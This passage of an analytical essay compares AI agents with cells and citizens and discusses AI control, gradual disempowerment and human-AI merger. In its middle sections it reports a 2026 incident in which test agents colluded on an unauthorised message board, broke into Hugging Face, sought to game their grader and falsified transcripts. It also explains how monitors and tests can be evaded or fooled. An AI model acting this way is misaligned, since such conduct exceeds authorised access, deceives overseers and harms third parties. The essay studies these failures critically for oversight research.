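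The model has a serious limitation when applied to states, because leaving a country is much harder than leaving a partner in a game. Aktipis lists several restraints on leaving, including emotional ties, past investment, fear of punishment and the lack of anywhere better to go, and notes that some may exist so that some people can exploit others. Repovac Nikšić (2022), in *Fighting Social Change*, observes that members of Popper's open society are free to enter and leave groups, while a closed society fixes people's membership in advance. By that standard even liberal states are partly closed. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 recognises a right to leave any country but no general right to settle in another, and about 96% of the world's people live in the country where they were born.

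The Scottish philosopher David Hume used this difficulty in 1748 to argue against the idea that people consent to a government by staying. He argued that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day has no real choice about leaving. He compared the peasant to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who does not consent to the captain's authority by staying aboard when he could leave only by jumping into the sea. Socrates could have left much more easily than the peasant, since Crito had friends in Thessaly ready to shelter him.

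Defectors can also leave, as when a company uses a country's roads and schools for years and then moves its profits abroad when the tax is due. The economist Albert Hirschman described another problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which is that exit (leaving a declining organisation) may weaken voice (staying and complaining), because the people who care most about quality are often the first to go. When a state school gets worse, the parents who would have pressed hardest for improvement may move their children to a private one. Loyalty can keep such people in place long enough to be heard.

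East Germany tried to stop its citizens from either leaving or complaining. About three million people had left by August 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall, and the Stasi suppressed those who complained. In September 1989 Hungary let East Germans cross its border into Austria, and tens of thousands went. Their departure alarmed people who had never protested before and encouraged them to speak up, as Hirschman acknowledged in a 1993 essay, although his theory had suggested that departures would weaken the opposition at home. In Leipzig, where demonstrators had earlier shouted "We want out", crowds began to shout "We're staying here". About 70,000 people marched there on 9 October, and a month later the government opened the Wall.

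## AI agents compared with cells and citizens

The march in Leipzig on 9 October 1989 could have ended in bloodshed. The government had thousands of armed men in the city, but local officials held them back, and nobody can be sure that all the men would have obeyed an order to shoot. A ruler whose soldiers were copies of one computer program would know that they would all act in much the same way, though they might all act wrongly.

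An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works through a task it is given in many steps, using other software. Training sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds. Anyone who has the weights can copy them exactly and run as many agents as the hardware allows. Two copies start identical but diverge because each works from its own task and notes. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it is supposed to act for. Saying that an agent "wanted" or "believed" something describes what it wrote and did, and leaves open whether it felt anything.

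### States as superhuman systems

Elsner (2025) argues in *The state as a model for AI control and alignment* that states are a precedent for superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), which other writers tend to treat as unprecedented. A state unites many different minds to achieve things no single person could, and Elsner considers systems of many AI agents the best candidates for superintelligence in practice. If so, philosophical arguments about how to govern states also bear on how to control AI.

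According to Elsner, two problems that worry AI researchers also occur in states. A principal-agent problem arises when someone acts on another's behalf but has different interests and better information. For example, a mayor who wants a bridge cannot easily tell whether an engineer recommends an expensive design to protect against floods or to benefit a relative's building firm. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of very different goals to require the same means. An atheist republic and a theocracy both want tax revenue, armed forces and information about their neighbours. Similarly, money, access and continued operation may be useful to an AI system with almost any long task.

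Elsner looks for remedies in checks and balances and in the philosopher Hannah Arendt's idea of legitimacy. Both describe how the preferences of a state's constituents limit what it does. In *On Violence* (1970), Arendt argued that even a tyrant needs helpers, and that a government loses its power when they stop obeying. She thought robot soldiers could change this by letting one man destroy whomever he pleased at the push of a button. *The state as a model for AI control and alignment* likewise warns that computing could destabilise the international order by reducing how many people take part in a state's decisions.

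Comparing AI agents with cells and citizens is more useful for understanding problems than for finding remedies. Hidden information causes trouble for all three. But East German officials could restrain their government because they had consciences and interests of their own, whereas developers normally try to make every copy of a model behave alike.

### A superorganism of copies

A whole brain emulation is a hypothetical program that imitates a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. He calls such groups superorganisms, using the word more loosely than Gardner and Grafen do.

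Superorganisms of emulations would get much of their advantage from deletion. An operator could save an emulation when it is rested and alert, run a copy for an hour's work, delete the copy and repeat, so that no copy grew tired. The operator could also train thousands of copies in different ways and keep only the best. Emulations that cared mainly about themselves would try to escape, but members of a superorganism would accept deletion. If wages fell to the cost of running an emulation, even a modest advantage in productivity could let a superorganism outbid its competitors for computers.

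Shulman suggests that some people would accept deletion because they would regard a copy with their memories as a continuation of themselves. He cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Opinions about a thought experiment are weak evidence of what people would do, but a few willing people would be enough for his argument, since each could be copied millions of times.

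Copies could also be unusually trustworthy. An operator could test a saved state exhaustively, run copies of it, and delete each copy before experience changed its values. Suppose a working copy's values have a 1% chance of changing each hour. After 100 hours, about 63% of the copies would have changed, but if the operator replaced every copy with a fresh one each hour, no more than about 1% would have changed at any time. However, any fault in the saved state that the tests missed would be present in every copy.

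Shulman noted that such copies could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force, and might enforce a liberal constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". They might also help two countries that distrust each other keep a treaty. Joint inspection teams, with copies loyal to each side, could be limited to short public messages and regularly reset to their saved states so that they could not carry military secrets home.

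In a 2010 Oxford seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman applied this reasoning to intelligent programs in general and compared the results with social insects. Today's AI agents already fit part of his description, since operators routinely shut down running copies when a task is finished. If such agents could feel, their acceptance of deletion would not by itself justify deleting them, just as a slave's obedience does not justify slavery.

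### Agreement with whom?

Shulman's superorganism has little internal conflict, but human examples show that members of a group can agree with one another and still disagree with a principal.

| | Agents share their principal's aims | Agents' aims conflict with their principal's |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents agree with one another** | Firefighters carry out a rescue plan they all support | Guards plan together to rob the bank they protect |
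| **Agents disagree with one another** | Doctors argue about how to cure a patient | Officials compete with one another for bribes |

Agreement among a body's cells helps secure their agreement with the body as a whole, because closely related cells that depend on the body to reproduce share its interests.

Copies of a model have no such link to their overseers. The copies share whatever training left in their weights, which may not be what the developer intended. If a developer rewards a model for passing tests, the model may learn to pass them by any means available, which AI researchers call reward hacking. Every copy then has the same fault, and the copies may help one another act on it.

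Copies of an AI agent can have opposed aims despite having identical weights, as when one bargains for a buyer and another for a seller. How far they cooperate depends on whether training has led them to favour their own task, the success of other copies or the wishes of a principal. A principal with disloyal agents may benefit when they quarrel. For example, a corrupt official who loses a bribe to a rival has a reason to report the rival.

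### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tested how well AI agents can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 AI agents set up or joined an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and broke into parts of its systems. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research spent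 six days at OpenAI investigating the events.

The investigators had an AI system label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The system could assign several motives to each agent. Most agents wanted to pass the test. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks cannot be solved in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They believed that an automated grader would check how they had reached their answers, and they hoped to find out how the grader worked.

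| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Wider access to computers and accounts | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack in the test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

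The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. The agents were also mistaken about the grader, which did not read the records of their work.

Some of the agents' cooperation resembled the by-product mutualism found in tumours, since an agent that had discovered something for its own use lost little by sharing it. But some agents risked failing their own tasks by volunteering for experiments that could help only others. Many of these volunteers had little computing budget left or believed their score was already lost, so the cost term in Hamilton's rule was small for them. One, however, still had a very large budget and hesitated to give up its chance of success before concluding, "Sacrifice rational." Another cancelled an experiment it had proposed itself when it judged the risk to its own task too high.

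The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data. But a search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

Participation rose rapidly from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% after one of them found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. This resembles Granovetter's model of a riot, in which each person waits to see how many others have joined. But the agents may each have responded independently to the discovery, and the rise alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

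About 95% of the agents ran on one internal research model, and their cooperation seems to support Shulman's expectation that copies will cooperate. The rest ran on a different OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also cooperated. OpenAI trained the main model for persistence and for collaboration between agents, according to a company statement quoted by CyberScoop. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had been leaving one another messages during training since May, and the main model had trained during that period. The incident therefore cannot show how much identical weights contributed to the cooperation. An experiment could test this by giving impossible tasks to groups of copies and to groups of unrelated models, with the same training in teamwork.

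The incident also does not show that the agents wanted to seize power. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reasoned a great deal about how to evade automated checks and very little about how to evade people. They did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although it was one of the two models under investigation and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. One investigator's personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack "a major warning shot". That seems fair, because hundreds of agents cooperated, some to their own disadvantage, on something they knew their principal had not authorised.

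### Borrowing from the immune system

OpenAI had several earlier warnings. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. OpenAI did not notice the suspicious activity that led it to the Hugging Face break-in until 19 July, six days after the break-in had ended. A killer T cell attacks a target it recognises without waiting for a group decision, which is part of the appeal of immune-like safeguards for AI.

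*Agent-Native Immune System* (Shen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an immune system for AI agents that keep memories, use tools and work with other agents, since these abilities expose them to more threats than a simple chatbot faces. Computer scientists have borrowed from immunology for decades. In 1994 Stephanie Forrest and her colleagues described a method modelled on the thymus, in which a program generates detectors at random, discards any that match normal activity, and uses the rest to detect abnormal activity.

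This method needs a reliable sample of normal activity. When agents began leaving messages in May, they used credentials that OpenAI had given them. Detectors calibrated that month might have learned to treat the messages as normal. A misbehaving agent resembles a cancer cell more than a germ, because it may have the same weights as a well-behaved one. A safeguard would therefore have to identify it by its actions, but the same action can be harmless in one task and forbidden in another.

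A company also has to stage attacks on its safeguards to find out which attacks they miss. Natural selection tested animals' immune systems, but a company cannot wait for it to test these safeguards.

Baldi and Segerie look beyond the immune system to everything that restrains dangerous people, and match each layer with a counterpart in AI.

| Restraint on people | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|
| Inborn empathy | Safer designs |
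| Upbringing | Training on human examples and feedback |
| Basic moral principles | A short written "constitution" for the model |
| Law | Detailed rules for each kind of task |
| People watching one another | AI systems that monitor other AI systems |
| Giving reasons and disclosing information | Explanations of how a model reached its answer |
| Police and prisons | Confinement and shutdown switches |

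The list is useful for noticing gaps, but it does not show that a layer that works in people will also work in AI. Baldi and Segerie call designing inborn empathy for AI an open problem. They add that children learn skills and values together over about two decades, whereas developers usually train a model first and align it with human values afterwards, all within about a year. They also point out that human restraints have not prevented wars or genocide.

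### When the parts adapt

Some machine-learning researchers doubt that ordinary engineering can control such systems. Engineers rely on dependable parts, separate modules and spare capacity, but the parts of a complex adaptive system respond to attempts to control them. For example, when a city widens a road to relieve congestion, the extra room can attract more drivers until the traffic is as bad as before.

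These researchers recommend strong oversight from the beginning of training. A model that starts with careless overseers could learn to fool them, then gradually improve its deception as the oversight improved. Only a large, sudden change would fool careful overseers, so a model that starts with them might never learn to deceive. The researchers also recommend a variety of models, limited aims and a willingness to leave some systems unbuilt.

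The July incident partly supports them. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the service that agents had been using to communicate, which erased their messages. It resumed the tests the next day, and by 8 July agents had found another way to communicate. But other failures were quite ordinary. For example, many separate jobs shared the same credentials, and incident responders did not know how important the message board was. Better engineering might have prevented much of this.

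Critics object that the argument's examples usually stop after one attempt at control. A city whose new road fills with traffic can add a toll and see whether it helps. Repeated correction is harder if one failure could be catastrophic, as with a tumour or a coup, but in July OpenAI had several chances to intervene before agents reached Hugging Face.

### What the safeguards need in order to work

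Layered checks, like those on a dividing cell, work well only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose three checks each miss one attack in ten. If their errors are independent, one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. But if one attack in twenty exploits a weakness that all three share, about 51 in 1,000 get through. In July, two barriers failed together because a single service became the agents' route both to the internet and to one another. OpenAI now lists the independence of its controls among the lessons. AI systems can have independent layers, but somebody has to design them that way and check for hidden connections.

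Dividing agents into compartments can make the layers easier to manage. If 1,200 agents can all contact one another, there are 719,400 possible pairs to watch, but splitting them into 120 sealed teams of ten reduces that to 5,400. The benefit disappears if the teams share any place where they can leave notes.

An AI monitor should not share the faults of the agent it watches. A T cell is closely related to the liver cell it inspects, and this helps the body, but a monitor with the same weights as the agent it watches may share the fault it is supposed to detect. Monitors from several developers would probably differ more, but developers train their models on much of the same text with similar methods, so it is necessary to measure how much the models' faults differ.

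A monitor must also be willing to report what it finds. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, suggest borrowing the leniency that competition authorities offer to the first cartel member to confess. The truck maker MAN revealed a price-fixing cartel and so avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. The European Commission fined other members a total of €2.93 billion. Platforms could similarly reward the first agent to report a conspiracy, which would put the conspirators in a prisoner's dilemma.

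Leniency depends on agents caring more about their own reward than about their accomplices. Aktipis's idea of shared fate shows how this can fail. Suppose an agent gives each accomplice's loss 5% of the weight it gives its own, and 100 accomplices would each lose one point if it reported them. The reward for reporting must then exceed five points to persuade it. Some of the July agents gave up their own chances to help others, so they might have refused a reward that would tempt most firms. Training agents to be honest with their principal may be more reliable, if developers can do it.

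Separation of powers requires office-holders who have different interests and can block one another without permission from a shared superior. Software can give agents the power to block one another, for instance by withholding a program's release password from the agent that writes it. Giving them different interests is harder, because one developer usually trains all the agents and can change any of them. The July agents invented their own vetoes but had little means of enforcing them. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead.

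Outside institutions can supply some of the missing independence. METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI for their assessment, but OpenAI agreed on the seven questions with them in advance and could remove non-public information from their report. A parliamentary inquiry or a court can usually demand more. Putting all the agents under one very powerful monitor would recreate the guardianship dilemma in software.

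Overseers can limit replication only if they control something that every copy needs. Most body cells can divide only a limited number of times because the ends of their chromosomes shorten at each division. Most cancers escape this limit by switching on an enzyme that rebuilds the ends. An AI agent needs its model weights and a computer to run on, and an operator who controls both can cap the number of copies more reliably than a body can limit cell division. The cap fails if somebody steals the weights or an agent sends them to a computer outside the operator's control.

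A cap on copies would not have been enough in July, when OpenAI itself started all the agents. Agents also passed knowledge to each other without copying weights. The agent that founded the main message board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer then directed hundreds of others. Ideas can outlive the agents that had them, as the Mafia's code has outlived its founders, so a limit on replication has to cover shared messages and memory too.

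Copying also makes punishment harder. A developer might alter 1% of a sanctioned model and release it as a new one with a clean record, whereas a convicted person who changes names keeps the same criminal record. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation in which simple programs learned by trial and error to keep prices high together, then stopped almost completely once researchers imposed a large enough penalty on prices above the market average. With large language models, it is much harder to establish which part of the training caused the collusion. Heavy penalties for every kind of coordination would also discourage useful teamwork.

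### Inspection, retraining and tests

In other ways, AI agents are easier to control than cells or citizens. A researcher can run the same model a thousand times from the same starting point, changing one detail each time, which police can't do with a suspect. Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' written reasoning, while detectives investigating the Mafia rarely find an honest record of what a member was thinking. If developers find a fault, they can retrain the model and replace every copy they control, whereas doctors have no comparable way to repair TP53 in every cell of a patient.

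Halting agents can be very effective. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time. The investigators think an outside process probably ended them, but do not know which one. Activity had fallen sharply before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

These advantages depend partly on agents not adapting to inspection. Unlike a tumour, an agent can read about how it is inspected. The July agents had read a paper about their test and planned around the grading they expected. One wondered whether its thoughts were being logged. Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though the investigators found only small, obvious trials of falsification. Baldi and Segerie also warn that a model's stated reasoning often does not match the process that produced its answer.

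Testers can honestly report a misleading rate of rule-breaking if a model recognises some of their tests. Suppose it breaks the rules in 2% of the tasks it takes to be real and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests, the testers will measure a rate of 0.4%, a fifth of the true figure. Running ten times as many of the same tests would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 0.4%.

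## Societies that come to depend on AI

A company can measure how often its AI agents break rules, but people could lose control of a society even if its agents broke none. A body constantly replaces individual cells but always needs cells, and states have needed citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Many comparisons of bodies with states rely on this mutual dependence. In Livy's story, the plebs who walked out of Rome were also its soldiers, and the senators feared that a foreign enemy would attack while the plebs were gone. If machines could have defended Rome, the senate might have seen no need to send Menenius Agrippa after the plebs or to grant them tribunes.

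### The argument for gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if no AI system ever seized power. The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve human preferences fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. They serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without human work and thought.
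3. If AI takes over the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people have.
5. Trouble spreads from one system to another, since money buys political influence and political influence brings in money.
6. If enough systems drift together, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence events, and may be unable even to keep themselves alive.

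The starting point is reasonable as a claim about averages. Around 1800, more than four in ten of the world's children died before the age of five, and today about one in 25 does. Governments and markets contributed greatly to this decline.

A state's need for its citizens can make even a selfish government useful to them. Suppose the government takes 30% of citizens' income, and spending 100 on a school raises the pupils' later income by 500. The treasury gets back 150, so the school pays for itself. If AI does most of the work and schooling adds only 200 to the pupils' income, the treasury gets back 60. A government that cared only about revenue would then close the school, even though the pupils would still gain twice what it cost.

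Voters could demand that the school stay open, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that votes alone can make up for the state no longer needing its citizens. If AI systems draft, apply and interpret the laws, the rules may become too complex for voters to follow. A government that can collect revenue and keep order without its citizens also has less to fear from ignoring them.

Automation may also change what voters know. *The Division of Understanding* (2026) presents an economic model in which people learn about the world through the knowledge their jobs require. Firms automate whatever saves the most labour, and the remaining tasks determine what workers understand. Automation therefore changes what workers understand even if everyone who loses a job finds another. For example, a bookkeeper who retrains as a carer learns about care homes but no longer sees how firms shift their profits, and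 may be less able to judge a finance minister.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) takes a harsher view of voting. It calls it "simply delusional" to expect democratic institutions to restrain AI and the companies behind it, because they have never done much to restrain economic power. This goes too far, since the top rate of US income tax was 91% for most of the 1950s. But the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage have argued that democracies taxed the rich so heavily mainly because of wars fought by mass armies, when people felt that those who had not fought should pay. If they are right, voting did most to restrain economic power when the state also needed the voters' sons as soldiers.

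The claim that AI will pursue bad incentives more effectively can hold even if every AI system obeys. Suppose a thousand firms each ask a loyal AI agent to win them a tax exemption. Each agent writes an excellent submission, the officials cannot keep up, and the treasury loses money that the firms' customers all depend on. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) says that alignment "does not generally compose", meaning that individually well-behaved systems can form a harmful collective.

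### The evidence from oil

A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum, complained that the paper contained too few concrete scenarios and empirical claims, but named its discussion of rentier states as an exception. Rentier states get most of their income from a natural resource, usually oil, so they need little tax from their citizens. If governments are responsive to their citizens because they need them, rentier states should be less responsive than others.

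*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) extends this reasoning to governments that would depend on taxes from AI. It recommends that legislatures pass such taxes early, before governments lose their reason to spend the money on citizens. It cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as evidence, saying that most of their citizens live in "abject poverty". That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which the World Bank classes as high-income countries and which give citizens free schooling and health care. Saudis do lack political power, since they have no elected national legislature and the king appoints the government. Oil money has made them fairly comfortable without giving them that power, so evidence about either living standards or political power does not settle the other.

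The statistical evidence is about control, and political scientists have argued over it for decades. In 2001 Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for differences such as income. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that oil producers may have been undemocratic for other reasons. They followed countries for much longer, some from the nineteenth century, and found that countries did not generally become less democratic as their resource income grew. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that foreign companies had kept much of the profit until governments took over their oil industries in the 1970s. They found that oil did make dictatorships less likely to become democracies after those takeovers.

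On balance, oil seems to help dictators survive more than it helps anyone overthrow a democracy. Norway had been a parliamentary democracy for decades when drillers found a major oil field in its waters in 1969, and it has remained one. But Norway still taxes its citizens heavily, so it is weak evidence about what happens when a government stops needing them.

Some Brazilian towns receive large royalties from offshore oil. Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels found in 2013 that these towns reported much higher spending, but that public services and household incomes improved far less than the spending implied. Residents could still vote out their mayors, but this did not get them good value for money they had not paid in taxes.

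Even a very rich oil state needs people to staff its army, hospitals and police. AI might eventually do all of this work, which makes it more dangerous than oil in that respect. But it may be less dangerous in another, because a ruler can seize an oil field with a few hundred soldiers, while the income from AI might be spread among many owners in many countries. Data centres are as easy to surround as oil fields, though, and whether the income is spread this widely depends on who owns them.

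The Gulf states also show a weakness in the argument. Foreigners make up nearly 90% of Qatar's population and do most of its work, yet they cannot vote, and for many years most needed their employer's permission to change jobs. Slave owners in the American South depended on slaves for almost everything they had. Being needed gives people influence only if they can refuse together, as the plebs did. If their work were lost, people who are now free to strike would therefore lose the most political influence, while those who never had that freedom would lose little.

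### Pensioners, dividends and the few at the top

Pensioners complicate the idea that influence depends on work. Most have stopped working and draw money from the state, but governments still court them. An article in The Political Quarterly argues that older voters put governments in an "electoral straitjacket", because they want low inflation to protect their pensions and so hold back investment in the young. A reply in the same journal says that pensioners are less selfish than this. Four in ten British pensioners want more spending on education, and only three in ten want more on pensions.

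Both articles treat the votes of people who do not work as effective, which is good evidence that such people need not become powerless. But pensioners vote in countries where most adults still have jobs, and where a government that cancelled elections would face strikes and police reluctant to obey. Their example shows what people can achieve by voting while the right to vote is secure, but not who would defend that right if hardly anyone's work mattered.

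A share in the profits could replace wages, though it would need defending too. Since 1982 Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor, facing a budget deficit, cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year. Alaskans still had the vote, and in 2018 they elected a successor who had promised larger payments.

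*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a different objection. It accepts that power may become concentrated in a few owners, executives and officials, but questions why they would lose it too. If AI systems do what their users want, the few dozen people who run the leading countries and companies have strong reason to avoid competing so fiercely that they end up powerless. One reply is that institutions outlast their leaders, so a chief executive who slows down for humanity's sake may lose the job to someone who does not. Another is that an AI system loyal to a government might tell a citizen that the government needs sweeping reform but decline to help the citizen achieve it.

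This is a good objection to the claim that all humans will lose power, but it makes little difference to anyone outside the few dozen who would keep it. It matters more for the choice of remedy, because limits on owners and officials would address concentrated power, while runaway competition between countries calls for agreements among them.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, restricting what AI may decide and strengthening people's control over institutions. They also call for research on "ecosystem alignment", or how to keep human values and agency within a whole civilisation of people and machines, but admit that nobody has a compelling picture of what success would look like. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours considers the problem potentially very important but is unsure what anyone could do about it.

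### One individual made of humans and AI

In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggest that if humans and AI depended on each other for long enough, they might go through a major transition, as mitochondria and the cells they live in did, and become a unit that natural selection acts on as a whole. Humans would provide reproduction and energy, and AI would handle information, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025). As early signs, the institute points to AI's influence on people's choice of partner, their careers and their access to education.

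The comparison with mitochondria is imperfect, because mitochondria began as a bacterium from outside, while humans made AI. So in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey asks when a product of a lineage could become part of a new individual. A product can also become a separate, hostile lineage, as the contagious cancers of Tasmanian devils did. He considers three routes for AI.

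| Route | How it works | Does the human–AI composite reproduce? |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent AI | AI systems do not replicate, but they last, improve through retraining and change which people do well | No |
| Replicating AI | AI systems form evolving lineages of their own, which become tied to human ones | It could, if the partnership passes to the next generation |
| Inherited AI | Children receive AI systems derived from those their parents used | Yes, once a stable rule ensures the transfer |

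In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) thinks that present-day language models broadly fit the description of persistent AI. Such systems can alter human evolution, but without offspring, the composite of human and AI stays largely outside what he counts as a full Darwinian individual. He calls inherited AI the clearest candidate for one. It would not require any change to human eggs or sperm, since copying algorithms from the parents' devices to the child's would be enough.

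Selection among families would still be very slow. If families with one kind of AI raised 10% more children than other families, and their children always inherited it, its share would grow from 10% of families to about 22% in ten generations, or some 250 years. Companies replace their models far more often than that. If every child received the latest version, families' AIs would differ only in the personal data and settings that parents had passed on.

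Rainey's example of businesses seems more plausible. A firm could store its routines, training methods and decision rules in an AI system, copy the system to a new site and recruit new staff around it. Because software can be copied exactly, the objection that firms inherit too little from one another would be somewhat weaker. Competition could then favour the combinations of AI and staff that copied themselves most reliably, and firms would tend to keep employees who complied with the system. But the owners could also redesign every branch at once, and the result would then owe more to their plans than to selection.

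The paper "does not predict that this will happen", according to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), but it does contain a warning. Units that merged into a new individual in the past lost autonomy, and the lineage that started the merger did not necessarily end up in charge. Humans could become like mitochondria, which are essential to the cell but subordinate to its nucleus. Qatar's foreign workers are in a milder version of that position.

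Hochberg, quoted by the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, says that such a change would not necessarily be threatening, because past losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of life. But that stability benefits the composite, and people, unlike mitochondria, have plans that the composite could interfere with. The composite would not necessarily have a mind that could enjoy its stability, either. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) treats what would make an evolutionary individual a cognitive one too as a separate question. Spencer put citizens before the state because they can feel and it cannot, and the same reason would apply here.

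### Should AI serve a human superorganism?

Some people see the merged whole as a goal. peteroldani (2025), in *The Superorganism Model for Aligning AI*, proposes that AI should serve society as a single living thing, because individuals want conflicting things. LessWrong's moderators rejected the post after their software flagged it as probably written by a language model. It is still worth examining because it spells out an inference that other writers leave vague:

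1. People disagree about what is good, so AI cannot be aligned with all of them.
2. Society is alive and consists of people, as a person consists of cells.
3. For four billion years, life has been forming larger groups with more power to act.
4. That direction is the right one.
5. AI should therefore serve the human superorganism by increasing its power to act.

Someone could accept that society is alive and still think that AI should serve the people. The conclusion rests on the further claim that evolution's direction is right, which the post defends by arguing that life "has already been holding this trajectory". *The path to alignment*, a shorter statement of the same view, even calls the resulting aim a "zero-error goal".

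Evolution has no such consistent direction. Tapeworms have lost the gut their ancestors had, and most living things are still single cells. Even a consistent trend would not show what anyone ought to do. Smallpox evolved, for example, and people were right to eradicate it. David Hume criticized moral arguments that move from what is to what ought to be without justifying the step.

Maximising power to act is also dangerous. Between 1931 and 1933 the Soviet government used prisoners to dig a canal from the White Sea to the Baltic. The canal increased what Soviet society could do, but thousands of the prisoners died. peteroldani, who calls for equal opportunity, public control over AI's priorities and limits on surveillance, would surely object. But these protections come from concern for individual people, and nothing in the model justifies them. In the model, the superorganism consists of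 functions such as food distribution and manufacturing, not of humans. If so, people whose functions AI performs better have no further claim on the superorganism. An AI system that served it faithfully could bring about the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

It is also unclear which superorganism AI should serve. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, which introduces a set of academic papers, describes two proposals for the higher-level unit: an entire society, or a closed group of people with its own culture. It calls this line of inquiry more speculative than the others. peteroldani writes of humanity as a whole but also says that a good leader must often put one nation's citizens first. In a war, an AI system would need guidance on whether to serve humanity as a whole or put one nation's citizens first.

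The company Softmax has a more careful version of the idea, which it calls "organic alignment". Softmax's *scaling alignment* says that liver and muscle cells do different work but share the goal of a flourishing organism, and that people and AI could come to share goals in the same way. The company objects to aligning AI by control from above, because that fails when whoever is in control is wrong. This criticism is fair, but cells are a poor model for the alternative because their cooperation rests largely on shared genes, which humans and AI systems do not have. Softmax is running simulations to see whether agents can learn to align in small groups, which could at least show whether mutual dependence can partly replace kinship as a basis for cooperation.

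### Refusing the merger

The history of mitochondria suggests useful questions about any partnership with AI: whether either side could survive without the other, what passes to the next generation, and which side gives up autonomy. It is a poor guide to whether people have to accept a merger with AI, because people, unlike bacteria, can make laws and choose to refuse.

*Why humans and AI must co-evolve into a single organism* claims that humans and AI can remain agents only if they do so. The essay compares five relationships, in which AI is an adversary, a slave, an isolated adviser, a god or a partner, and concludes that only partnership within one "hybrid organism" is stable. It argues that restraint cannot last because organisations that tightly restrict AI will lose to those that give it more freedom. But the essay assumes deep integration from the start, which leaves little room for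 refusing it. Competitors can also agree to common limits. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, although any one manufacturer would have lost business by giving them up alone.

The essay's own safeguards do not need a merger either. It proposes that moving money or launching weapons require approval from several human-supervised systems that run different code. It also recommends having many competing AI systems instead of one. A legislature could require both while treating AI as a tool. European Union law already gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions made by software alone.

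Societies can also put resources into keeping an ability they seldom use. Few Swedes still pay in cash, but since 2021 the law has required the country's largest banks to keep providing cash services. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellites had made it seem unnecessary, and brought it back in 2015, partly out of concern that an enemy might disable the satellites.
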